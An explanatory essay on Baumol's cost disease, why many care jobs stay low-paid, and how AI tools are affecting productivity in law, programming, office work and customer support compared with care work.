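The forecast is reassuring about growth but much less so about care, because the model's stagnant group combines hospitals with law firms, hotels and casinos. People may well replace an evening at a casino with a video game, but they can't replace a night nurse so easily. The forecast also doesn't mean that the relative price of care will stop rising, since in the model people turn away from stagnant services because their relative price rises.

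### Schools and hospitals

Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, examined American education and health care in more detail. They found that, after adjusting for inflation, schooling and college cost more than five times as much in 2016 as in 1950, and health care more than three times as much. New cars halved in price over the same period, but car maintenance became nearly twice as expensive. This contrast is useful because most of the usual complaints about schools and hospitals don't apply to car repair.

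Administration can't have driven the increase in spending at public universities, because its share of that spending stayed at about 16 percent from 1980 to 2014. Malpractice payments are too small to explain much of the rise in health care costs. They came to about $12 of the roughly $10,000 spent per person each year.

They then tried to show that labour costs explain the rise. Real spending on teaching per teacher rose from about $34,000 in 1950 to $89,000 in 2013, and schools also employed more teachers per pupil. Together these changes roughly match the fivefold increase in spending per pupil. In health care, they report that the real incomes of doctors and nurses have tripled since 1960, and that there are more than twice as many of each per person.

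In their broader test of 139 industries from 1987 to 2016, prices rose most where total factor productivity grew slowly and a large share of the workers had college degrees. This refines Baumol's theory by suggesting that a service has to match what the particular kind of worker it needs can earn elsewhere. Graduates' pay was rising, so prices rose fastest in services that relied on graduates.

Neither regulation nor the market share of the largest firms explained much of the difference between industries. But the regulation measure counts only federal rules, and it is US states that license nurses and hairdressers and set staffing rules for nurseries. The test therefore provides little evidence about the regulations that matter most in care.

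Helland and Tabarrok attribute the high cost of some services to causes other than Baumol's cost disease. A subway line in New York or Los Angeles costs two to ten times as much to build as one in other rich countries, which they blame on inefficient union contracts and a legal system that gives many parties a veto. House building, which also depends on labour, has become only about 40 percent more expensive since 1950.

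They suggest using quantities to distinguish the Baumol effect from waste. When the Baumol effect raises a service's price, people can still buy more of it, as Americans did with teachers and doctors, but when waste raises the price, people buy less and put up with old subways. The test is helpful but not decisive, because insurance and public subsidies can also keep demand growing while a service becomes more wasteful.

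Econlib's response to the book *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* (2019) accepts that the Baumol effect is important but doubts that it accounts for even half of the price rise in education and health care. It gives more weight to licensing and to immigration rules that limit the supply of workers. In a later exchange on Econlib, one of the book's authors replied that a single theory explains many pairs of price changes, such as cheaper shoes and more expensive shoe repairs, while rival theories need a new story for each industry. This is a good argument that the effect exists across the economy, but it doesn't show how much of a hospital bill the effect explains.

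### Whose wages went up?

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander called the book's case "pretty convincing" but objected that the real wages of American factory workers had hardly risen for decades. If so, factory wages could not have pulled up the pay of teachers and doctors. He also questioned whether that pay had risen at all. Official salary tables showed teachers earning only 6 percent more in real terms than in 1970, although the cost per pupil had more than doubled.

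Tabarrok answered on his blog that long-run data are never conclusive, and compared the Baumol effect to a sea level that rises slowly beneath the tides. This disappointed Alexander, who had challenged the theory's central mechanism. He added in *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) that salaries and benefits together had taken a shrinking share of education budgets between 1990 and 2016, which is odd if they were causing the increase.

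But he also conceded that rising pay elsewhere might explain part of the 200 to 300 percent rise in the cost of education and health care. Teachers, nurses and doctors are college graduates, so their alternative is another graduate job rather than factory work. He thought pay in those alternatives might have risen by 50 to 100 percent.

Some of the disagreement about teachers comes from the choice of starting year. Helland and Tabarrok begin in 1950 and say that spending per teacher grew by far the fastest before 1970, the year Alexander's salary figures start. Both could be right, because teachers' pay may have risen quickly and then stalled along with wages elsewhere, as Baumol's assumption of a common wage would predict.

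But the cost of schooling kept rising after 1970, which flat salaries can't explain. Between 1980 and 2007, American schools increased their staff per 100 pupils by 25 percent, from 10 to 12.5, while real spending per pupil doubled. Some of the remaining increase could come from more expensive benefits, which Helland and Tabarrok's measure of teaching costs includes along with salaries. Even so, the evidence for Baumol's mechanism in schools is much stronger before 1970 than after.

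The evidence for the model is weaker for doctors. Alexander found sources suggesting that their real pay rose by about 60 percent between 1960 and 2005, with little change after 1975, whereas Helland and Tabarrok report that it tripled. Baumol's own figures fit Alexander's account better. In any case, doctors' pay makes up only about a fifth of American health spending. Alexander adds that medical schools and licensing limit the number of doctors, so their pay may not behave as it would in an ordinary labour market. Home care aides face no comparable barrier, so their pay should depend more directly on what nearby employers offer.

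He had also objected that the Baumol effect can't make a service less affordable, yet private college had become less affordable. An average man needed five months' work to pay for a year at a private college in 1971 and 14 months' work in 2016. He later withdrew the objection, accepting that the effect can make a service less affordable for people whose own pay has not kept up. Fees can also rise faster than costs. At American public colleges, students' share of the cost rose from about 50 percent in 2000 to nearly 75 percent in 2015. Changes in subsidies could similarly distort any study that uses childcare fees to measure the cost of childcare.

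### Two different labour markets

There is good evidence for Baumol's prediction about prices. The output of stagnant industries became relatively more expensive in the United States, Switzerland and Japan, and the pattern holds in industries with reliable measurements. The size of the effect is less certain, because firms in progressive industries sometimes kept part of their productivity gains instead of cutting prices further.

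For wages, Nordhaus's test and later tests like it measure only whether an industry's pay follows its own productivity, and on the whole it does not. That removes one reason to expect care pay to lag, but it could still fall behind for reasons unrelated to productivity, which these tests would not detect.

Helland and Tabarrok estimate that nurses' real incomes have tripled since 1960, while those of barbers and bus drivers have hardly changed. Yet productivity has grown no faster in haircutting than in nursing. Average incomes rose by about 50 percent over the period, so barbers' pay fell by about a third relative to the average. A model with a single wage for the whole economy can't explain this difference. It makes more sense if nurses' pay follows that of other graduates, while barbers' pay follows that of other workers without degrees.

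Figures from the Institute for New Economic Thinking imply that average pay in stagnant sectors fell from about 21 percent above the national average in 1990 to about 8 percent below it in 2016. Some of that fall may reflect growth in low-paid occupations rather than slower pay rises within the same job. Either way, past pay trends give registered nurses more reason than home care aides or childcare workers to expect their pay to keep up with the average.

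## Why are many care jobs low-paid even as care gets dearer?

Nurses and aides differ in how much they earn today as well as in how their pay has changed. In May 2025, the median American job paid $24.51 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Home health and personal care aides, the country's largest occupation with 4.3 million jobs, earned $17.21, while registered nurses earned $46.90.

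| Job (United States, May 2025) | Median pay | Share of the median for all jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare workers | $16.82 an hour | 69% |
| Home health and personal care aides | $17.21 an hour | 70% |
| Preschool teachers | $18.34 an hour | 75% |
| Nursing assistants | $20.32 an hour | 83% |
| All jobs | $24.51 an hour, or $50,980 a year | 100% |
| Elementary school teachers | $63,970 a year | 125% |
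| High school teachers | $72,040 a year | 141% |
| Registered nurses | $46.90 an hour | 191% |

Some care jobs therefore pay less than three quarters of the median, while others pay nearly twice the median. In childcare, only a tenth of workers earn $22.12 an hour or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 39-9011.00*, so at least nine in ten earn less than the median for all jobs.

Some of these workers also earn less in a year than their hourly rates suggest. Median annual earnings in direct care jobs, such as home care aide and nursing assistant, are just under $26,000 because so many of the workers are part-time, according to the *DCW Key Facts Report 2025* (2025) from PHI, an American organisation that studies these jobs. The official survey leaves out people who are employed directly by households, so it misses most nannies.

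In England, care workers outside local government earned a median of £12.60 an hour in December 2025, only 39p above the legal minimum (Homecare Association, 2026). At 37.5 hours a week, that is about £24,600 a year, or 63 percent of the UK full-time median of £39,039 in April 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *UK median full time salary rises to 39039*, 2025). Experienced staff earn on average only 10p an hour more than newcomers, according to Healthcare Management's *Care workers' pay just above minimum wage, data reveals*. IPC's *Evaluation of pay structures to support recruitment and retention in social care* (2026) describes similarly small differences between junior and senior care roles in Wales.

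Aides' low pay is compatible with the cost disease, because a low wage can still grow as fast as other wages. Several things could explain why aides earn only 70 percent of the median, and some of them could also lower that share over time.

### How large is the care penalty?

Part of the gap reflects qualifications, since nurses and schoolteachers need degrees or licences and most aides don't. The care penalty is the gap that remains after allowing for skills, experience and working conditions. England, Budig and Folbre (2002), in *Wages of Virtue*, estimated it from a survey that followed young Americans from job to job. They compared what the same person earned in care jobs and in other jobs, so the penalty can't be explained by care attracting people who would earn little anywhere. They also allowed for many features of each job, including the share of women in the occupation. Care jobs,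 which included teaching and health care as well as childcare, still paid roughly 5 to 10 percent less. The penalty applied to men too, though fewer men do these jobs.

Hirsch and Manzella (2015), in *Who Cares—and Does It Matter?*, found a smaller effect. They scored every occupation by how much helping and concern for others it involves, rather than sorting jobs into care and non-care. Among people who changed jobs, a one-standard-deviation rise in that score went with about a 2 percent fall in pay.

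People who change jobs are not a random sample. A mother might accept less money to move from an office to a nursery because the hours suit her. But even if the larger estimate is right, it accounts for only a fraction of the 30 percent pay gap between aides and the median job.

The rest of the gap may still be unfair. These studies compare jobs with similar skill requirements, so the result depends on which skills the researchers count. Calming a frightened man with dementia takes skill, but a measure based on years of schooling will not capture it.

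One explanation for the penalty is that some people like looking after others and will do it for less. Carers also become attached to their clients, who would be the first to suffer if the carers went on strike or resigned, and employers can take advantage of that. Another explanation is that people undervalue work that mothers have traditionally done at home without pay. The estimates can't separate these explanations very well.

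### Benefits that no customer pays for

Another problem, which the economist Nancy Folbre has emphasised in *The Invisible Heart* (2001) and elsewhere, is that good care benefits people who never pay for it. A toddler who learns to share and to manage her temper will later be a better colleague and neighbour, and probably pay more tax, but the nursery can't charge her future employer. Parents pay only for what the care is worth to them, and some may not be able to afford even that.

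This is a strong argument that a market will provide too little care, but it doesn't by itself explain low pay. In Baumol's model, a nursery whose customers wouldn't pay enough for it to match factory wages would shrink or close, and the carers who kept their jobs would still earn the same as factory workers. Weak demand lowers carers' pay only if they can't easily move to other work or are unwilling to leave.

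American kindergarten teachers in local public schools, which taxpayers fund, earned a median of $63,890 in May 2025. Those in daycare centres, where parents pay much of the cost, earned $46,920. Some of the difference must come from qualifications, since public schools require a state licence and private ones typically don't. But a 36 percent gap within one occupation suggests that the source of the money matters too.

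### Employers that can hold pay down

An employer has monopsony power if it can pay less than its rivals without losing many workers. The usual measure is the elasticity of labour supply to the employer, written ε, which is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 percent. In the textbook model:

wage = ε/(1 + ε) × what one more worker adds to revenue

With an elasticity of 4, workers receive 80 percent of what they add. With an elasticity of 1, they receive half.

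Hospitals are a plausible place to look for this because many towns have only one or two. *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?* (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs, 2010) studied US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which moved from national to local pay scales for nurses in 1991. The change raised pay at some hospitals much more than at others. The hospitals that raised pay gained few extra nurses, and the paper estimated a short-run elasticity of only about 0.1. At that elasticity, the formula would give nurses 9 percent of what they add to revenue, which is not believable. The long-run elasticity is presumably much higher, because nurses have more time to move over several years. Still, the study suggests that a hospital can underpay its nurses for a while without losing many of them.

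Matsudaira (2014), in *Monopsony in the Low-Wage Labor Market?*, found the opposite for nursing assistants. A 2000 California law set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes, and homes below the minimum had to hire many more assistants. If these homes had monopsony power, they would have had to raise pay to attract the extra staff. But they hired them without raising pay relative to homes that already complied.

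So the evidence for monopsony is better for nurses than for nursing assistants, even though nurses are better paid. This makes sense because nurses' training is worth most in hospitals, which leaves them few alternative employers. Nursing assistants could work in another care home, a shop or a hotel, but none of these pays very much.

### When the payer sets the rate

Governments have a different kind of power over pay, since they buy much of the care that private firms provide. Suppose a state pays a home care agency $27 for each hour with a client, and the agency needs $7 of that for insurance and office staff. The remaining $20 has to cover the hour with the client and 12 minutes of driving, so the agency can pay at most $16.67 per hour worked. If a nearby shop raises its pay to $19, the agency can't match that unless the state raises its rate.

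In Baumol's model, the price of care would rise until care agencies could keep their staff. When a government fixes the price, jobs go unfilled instead, and people wait for care or go without. Care England's *Briefing pay in the adult social care sector in England* mentions high vacancy rates and a projection that the sector may need almost 470,000 more posts by 2040. *Understanding the adult social care market in England* (Li and Hussein, 2026) notes that fewer than half of requests for state-funded care in England led to any public funding. The official price can therefore stay nearly flat while families pay more for private care or do more of the work themselves.

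Wages make up a particularly large proportion of home care costs, according to The King's Fund's *Workforce and carers*, so tight rates are especially hard on the sector. But they can't be the main reason for low pay in American childcare, where parents pay most of the bills. Childcare workers earn even less than nursing assistants, whose employers depend heavily on public insurance.

### Easy to enter

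All the jobs in the table that pay less than the overall median require little formal training, except preschool teaching. When an employer needs another aide, it can choose from millions of people who could start within weeks, so it doesn't have to offer much more than they already earn. Preschool teachers typically have a two-year college degree but earn only $18.34 an hour, so a qualification doesn't guarantee good pay. One raises pay most when the law requires workers to have it and someone can pay for it, as with nurses.

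Migration adds to the number of people who can do the work. Cortés (2008), in *The Effect of Low-Skilled Immigration on U.S. Prices*, compared American cities and found that a 10 percent increase in low-skilled immigrants' share of the labour force lowered the price of services such as housekeeping and gardening by about 2 percent. Prices probably fell because wages did, mostly for other immigrants. Home care jobs are similarly easy to enter, so a similar effect is likely there. However, Cortés measured prices for household services in general, and her result may not apply to care that governments pay for.

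Migration policy can also change quickly. The British government has ended the visa route for care workers based abroad, a route the Institute for Government calls "a vital source of staff". If migration had been holding pay down, English providers should now have to raise it, unless the rates they receive from public bodies are too low. The minimum wage complicates this test. The Low Pay Commission, which recommends its level, has to keep it at or above two thirds of median hourly earnings, so the law ties the lowest care wages to the median regardless of migration.

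### Where the common wage breaks down

American pay data suggest that nurseries have to match wages in shops and restaurants, rather than in factories as Baumol assumed. In May 2025, the median hourly wage was $16.82 for childcare workers, $16.94 for waiters, $17.03 for retail salespeople and $17.21 for both home care aides and hairdressers. These five jobs involve very different work, but their medians are within 40 cents of each other. Registered nurses, at $46.90, earned nearly as much as computer programmers, at $48.26.

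As with the pay trends since 1960, Baumol's common wage seems to operate separately in at least two labour markets, a division economists call segmentation. Workers move fairly freely between jobs in the same segment, but qualifications, licences and a shortage of openings make it hard to move up to a better-paid one. An aide can credibly threaten to leave for a shop job, but that won't get her $25 an hour. The shops, restaurants and salons where she could work instead mostly have slow or moderate productivity growth too, so rapid progress in software affects her pay only indirectly.

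A different tradition in economics starts from segmentation. In 1954 the development economist W. Arthur Lewis described poor countries with a small modern sector and a large traditional one, mostly farming. Modern jobs paid better but were scarce, and the many underemployed farm workers who wanted them kept modern wages from rising. Several economists think rich countries are now going through Lewis's process in reverse.

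Storm (2017), in *The New Normal*, argues that the United States has split into a dynamic sector that sheds jobs and a stagnant sector that acts as "an employer of last resort". In his account, people who lose good jobs can't afford to stay unemployed, so they take whatever service work they can find. In Baumol's account, by contrast, workers move into services because service employers have to offer competitive pay to attract them. Service employment grows in both accounts, so growth in care jobs can't settle which is right.

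In *Goodwin, Baumol & Lewis* (2021), Rada, Schiavone and von Arnim assume that a rise in the stagnant sector's share of jobs slows both productivity growth and real wage growth across the economy. They call the result Baumol dynamics if productivity growth slows more, and Lewis dynamics if wage growth slows more. For example, if moving a tenth of all workers into stagnant jobs cut productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, a 0.1-point cut in wage growth would mean Baumol dynamics, and a 0.5-point cut would mean Lewis dynamics. In the Lewis case, the direct effect is to lower labour's share of national income.

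The conclusion that growth slows holds in every version of the model. Labour's share can fall in only one version, which combines Lewis dynamics with profits that don't shrink much when jobs are plentiful. But the model assumes its wage effect, and it has a single economy-wide wage, so it can't show how far a carer's pay would fall behind an engineer's. The model shows that the story is consistent, but evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

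*The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share Across Sectors* (Mendieta-Muñoz, Rada and von Arnim, 2019) tracks pay, productivity, jobs and prices from 1948 to 2017 in 14 sectors of the private American economy, excluding real estate. Jobs moved into stagnant sectors, and the relative prices of those sectors rose, which fits the cost disease. The evidence is much weaker for Baumol's explanation, that pay in stagnant sectors catches up with pay elsewhere. In manufacturing, pay kept pace with productivity until 1979 and then fell far behind. Meanwhile, workers moved into sectors with lower pay.

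Care workers' pay could therefore keep pace with factory workers' pay and still rise very little as productivity grows, because factory workers' pay isn't rising much either. The rest of the productivity gains go to profits.

The dual-economy account does not easily explain vacancies, however. If the stagnant sector had a surplus of workers with nowhere else to go, English care providers should be able to fill their posts. Payer-set rates may explain why they can't, because a care home that can offer only a few pence above the legal minimum will lose recruits to a supermarket even when plenty of people want work. If so, surplus labour keeps pay low across the bottom of the labour market, and fixed rates keep care near the lower end of that range.

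### What computers did to service pay

Computers are the closest precedent for AI. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, Autor and Dorn (2013) studied 1980 to 2005, when computers were taking over routine tasks such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work. Many people without degrees had made a living from those tasks. Computers couldn't clean a hotel room or help a patient get dressed, so such jobs remained.

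The two economists compared 722 local labour markets. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their low-skilled workers moved into service jobs. These jobs include aides and childcare workers as well as waiters, cleaners and security guards. Nationally, service jobs' share of the hours worked by people without a college education rose by more than half.

The real hourly pay of these workers in service jobs rose by about 11 percent over the 25 years, even though an influx on that scale might have been expected to lower it. That is only 0.4 percent a year, and graduates did far better, but pay grew faster at the bottom and the top than in the middle. In Autor and Dorn's model, displaced workers compete for service jobs while cheaper goods and rising incomes increase the demand for services. Pay in services rises relative to pay in routine work if it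 is harder for consumers to replace services with goods than for firms to replace routine workers with computers.

Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, reported that service jobs kept growing after 2000 but that their pay generally fell. He thought one likely reason was that people who had lost mid-level jobs were moving into service work. The pay gains before 2000 owed much to the late 1990s, when employers of every kind were short of workers. Together, the two periods suggest that automation elsewhere can raise or lower pay in services, depending on how many other employers are hiring.

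### Which of these causes AI can change

AI could change segmentation and entry most directly, since both depend on which other jobs exist. In May 2025, the United States had 2.6 million customer service representatives, who earned a median of $21.53 an hour. A representative who lost a job at that wage and became a home care aide at the median wage would earn 20 percent less. If enough people did the same, crowding could push aides' pay down further.

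Employers' power over pay also depends on what other jobs workers can get. A hospital can hold down nurses' pay more easily when nurses have fewer other jobs to choose from, and it would have to compete harder if AI created attractive new jobs for them.

The computer precedent may be misleading for nurses and teachers. Computers mostly replaced routine work and made graduates more productive, so pay rose in the jobs that a nurse or teacher might otherwise have chosen. AI can do much of what graduates do. If it lowered the pay of programmers and office professionals, hospitals and schools would have lower salaries to match. Licences would keep unqualified applicants out of nursing, but young people who might once have studied programming could train as nurses instead, which would add to the supply after a few years.

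AI has much less effect on the other causes. It doesn't make carers less attached to their clients, or let nurseries charge the strangers who benefit when a child is brought up well. It also doesn't set the hourly rate a state pays for home care, although it might change the tax revenue available to fund it. A fixed public rate can keep aides' pay from rising even when AI makes every other local employer raise pay.

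## Where is AI raising productivity, and where is it not?

AI can make care more expensive through Baumol's mechanism only if it raises output per hour faster in other work than in care. The best evidence on other work comes from experiments in which researchers give an AI tool to some workers, chosen at random. Most of these experiments find gains, which range from about 1 percent to more than 100 percent, but some workers became slower or did worse work.

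*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises the best-known early experiments, which tested tools that are now several generations old. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity by 14 to 15 percent on average and by 34 percent for novices. Peng and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant finished a set task 56 percent faster, and Noy and Zhang found large time savings in professional writing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that management consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those who worked without it. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, cite that result to argue that adopting AI does not guarantee a productivity gain.

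### Customer support and software

The effect was much smaller in a much larger trial of customer support. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 newly hired support agents an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Ni, Wang and colleagues analysed the resulting 2.56 million chats in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Agents with the assistant identified the problem 8.2 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter, or about six seconds. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back with the same problem just as often. Service got worse among the best-rated fifth of agents, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

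This trial measured only the effect of AI that assists human agents. Alibaba's customers talk to a chatbot first and reach an agent only if it can't help them. The estimate excludes any labour the chatbot saves, which could be far more than six seconds a chat.

Results for programmers have changed quickly. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning programmers needed 18 percent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 percent less, though neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many programmers refused to take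 part or held back tasks rather than work without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Early in 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers coding agents, programs that write and change code with little supervision. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, compared early adopters' output with a forecast based on colleagues who never used the tools. Over about four months, adopters completed about 24 percent more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) than forecast, with an uncertainty range of 14.5 to 33.7 percent.

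The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. An engineer can also raise the count by splitting work into smaller packages, and all three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools. But when the researchers repeated the calculation with a false start date, adopters and non-adopters did not diverge. The gain had not clearly faded by the end of April, and it was in addition to any earlier gain from Microsoft's older AI coding tools.

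### Office work, consulting and law

*Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 office workers at a multinational industrial company. Workers with AI finished all three tasks faster. The quality of their work improved when they had to present existing knowledge or create something new, but fell when they had to gather information. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,174 adults, in which AI improved everyone's performance on a business problem and less-educated people gained the most.

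Company records are harder to interpret. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used activity data from Microsoft's office software at several large companies to estimate that frequent AI users carried out 21.2 percent more actions such as writing in Word and communicated 7.1 percent more. These figures measure activity rather than output, so they would rise even if the extra work were useless.

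AI also lets people do work they were not trained for. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave data-science problems to 573 consultants who were not data scientists. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, but lower than data scientists. Once they lost access, they were no better at answering technical questions, so they had not learned the skill. Who benefits can also depend on the task. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial of AI design tools, found that product managers saved time only on simpler edits, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one.

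Some of the largest gains are in law. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students used either a specialised legal tool or o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and became more productive at five of six tasks. The gains were about 38 to 115 percent with the legal tool and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. In a newer trial with about 100 students, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

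AI has brought a more modest gain in reviewing requests for default judgments, which debt collectors can win when debtors don't respond. Courts need help with this task. In Los Angeles, court lawyers have about four minutes to check each request. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the evidence in the case file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 25.9 percent faster and 6.0 percent more accurate.

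### Why faster tasks add up to less

These percentages apply to tasks, and most jobs consist of many tasks. If a task takes up a share s of working time and AI cuts the time it needs by a fraction f, then:

new output per hour = old output per hour ÷ (1 − sf)

If a lawyer spends a fifth of her time drafting and AI halves that time, her output per hour rises by 11 percent. Even if drafting took no time, her output would rise by only 25 percent, because she would still have to meet clients and appear in court. At Alibaba, the average chat lasted nearly eight minutes and identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of that, so a tool that identified it instantly would have shortened chats by less than 8 percent.

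Many workers use AI tools little or not at all. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries found that 69 percent of businesses use AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among American firms as widespread but shallow, and reports that measured gains lag behind those executives perceive. Rowe (2025) reported for Tech.co that, in Danish research on real jobs, chatbots saved their users only about 3 percent of their working time.

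Heavy use of AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity. One medical-device company told each of about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Less Is More* that 31 percent of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company halved the target, queries fell by 30 percent, but the number of useful ones hardly changed, and sales staff sold 7 percent more.

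Firms may need to change how they work before they benefit much from AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Such reorganisation takes longer than the few weeks of a typical experiment.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found no systematic sign that demand for outside lawyers fell faster after 2022 in the legal specialties where AI performs best. Such a pattern might be expected if AI were already transforming legal work, because companies could do more of that work themselves. One possible reason for its absence is that complex cases require many steps, and in an October 2026 test the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of such assignments. Even a model that fails at one step in ten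 can save a lawyer a lot of time without being able to replace her.

### What the national figures show

The clearest sign of faster productivity growth is in the American information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector was already progressive in Baumol's sense, with growth averaging 7.68 percent a year since 2010, so AI can explain at most about six percentage points of the latest rise.

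The sector employs only 1.8 percent of American workers, but they produce about four times as much per head as the average worker, so it makes up roughly 7 percent of the economy. If AI were responsible for all six extra percentage points of growth there, and the pace continued, it would add about 0.4 points to national growth.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the paper attributes this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. A Federal Reserve staff note from July 2026 also found "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in output and labour data.

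AI's effects on productivity have been small so far, and economists disagree about how large they could become. According to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that it was difficult to arrive at very large gains for the whole economy, while Erik Brynjolfsson sees the potential for "massive" ones. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, lean towards Brynjolfsson's view and expect large and lasting effects as firms learn to use the technology.

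Baumol's model also requires productivity in the progressive sector to grow every year, but a short experiment can measure only a single jump. If all programmers gained 24 percent once and then stopped improving, that would come to 2.2 percent a year over a decade and nothing afterwards. The productivity gap between programming and care work would keep widening only if AI tools kept improving. They are improving quickly at the moment. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, so most of the experiments described here tested tools much weaker than today's.

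### How exposed are care jobs?

Economists can't run an experiment on every occupation, so they also estimate each occupation's AI exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. They usually start from O*NET, the US government's database of what each job involves. One widely used score, by Eloundou and colleagues, is based on people's judgments of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The score is the share of a job's tasks that a model could speed up this much on its own, plus half the share for which it would need extra software. A job with ten tasks would score 0.5 if a model could speed up three of them this much alone and another four with extra software. Felten and colleagues instead look at the abilities each job requires, such as reasoning or reading, and how far AI has them too.

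Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, found that occupations involving more relational work had higher AI exposure scores. Wong compared 746 occupations using an index that averages ten O*NET ratings of how important certain activities and skills are to a job, including caring for others, noticing people's reactions, teaching and negotiating.

This is because both measures also reflect cognitive complexity. Professional jobs tend to involve a lot of analysis and a lot of dealing with people, and exposure scores mainly reflect the analysis. When Wong compared occupations of similar cognitive complexity, most of the link disappeared. The table shows the strength of the link on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

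| Exposure measure | Link with relational content | Link at similar cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Felten and colleagues, AI in general | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Felten and colleagues, language models | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Registered nurses and elementary school teachers therefore have high exposure scores, as do office clerks, secretaries and paralegals. The score measures how much of the work AI could speed up but doesn't distinguish augmentation from automation, so AI may affect these jobs differently. If AI took over the exposed tasks, a clerk might have little left to do, while a nurse would still have patients to look after.

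Home care aides and childcare workers probably score lower than nurses on Wong's index of cognitive complexity, since the index correlates strongly with pay (0.78) and these jobs are among the lowest-paid in care. An exposure score is therefore more informative about the difference between a nurse and an aide than about the difference between care and office work.

Wong argues that AI will never take over the relational part of work, because language models learn from records and no record fully captures what a teacher notices when a pupil stops listening. That may be right about teaching a seven-year-old, but applying it to every job that involves people is risky. Customer service representatives also rank as highly relational in his index. Yet by his account, IKEA's chatbot was resolving about 47 percent of customer inquiries within two years, presumably mostly routine ones such as questions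 about deliveries, and the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as design consultants.

Care work therefore resists automation because someone has to be physically present, which is a more specific requirement than human contact. An aide has to be in the room to help a man out of bed, and a parent pays a nursery to have an adult watching the child. Wong's index doesn't measure physical presence. Because it leaves out skills such as a surgeon's touch, he calls it a conservative estimate of what AI can't learn.

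### The new dividing line

In 1967 Baumol's progressive sector was mainly manufacturing, and in 1995 he still listed legal services among the industries with slow productivity growth. In the experiments, some of the largest gains are now in law, programming and other office work. If those gains spread, fast productivity growth will no longer separate manufacturing from services. Productivity could grow quickly in law firms and accountancy as well as in car making, and nursery care would become more expensive relative to contracts and tax returns as well as manufactured goods such as kettles.

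The workers also differ from those in Baumol's example, where a carer had to be paid as much as a factory worker. Graduates do much of the work that AI is speeding up, and some of them earn several times as much as a childcare worker. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives expected larger gains, especially in high-skill services and finance. The experiments can't show whether employers in these industries will want more workers or fewer.

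Sometimes AI will speed up only part of a job. Suppose a nurse spends a quarter of her shift on records. If AI halves the time she spends on each patient's records, she can care for 14 percent more patients. If it eliminates the paperwork, she can care for 33 percent more. Her productivity would then level off because there would be no paperwork left to cut, just as television's savings from cheaper transmission leveled off.

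### Is care still the stagnant sector?

None of the experiments described here studied people who bathe, feed or look after others. The experiments show that AI can raise productivity in other kinds of work, but the lack of trials in care doesn't show that AI would fail there.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* reports that Nordström Skans and colleagues (2026) found less scope for AI to make work more efficient in Sweden's welfare sector than in the rest of its economy. The gap narrowed between 2013 and 2022, though, before generative AI came into wide use. The estimate relies on an exposure measure, which captures what AI could do rather than what Swedish hospitals and schools have done with it.

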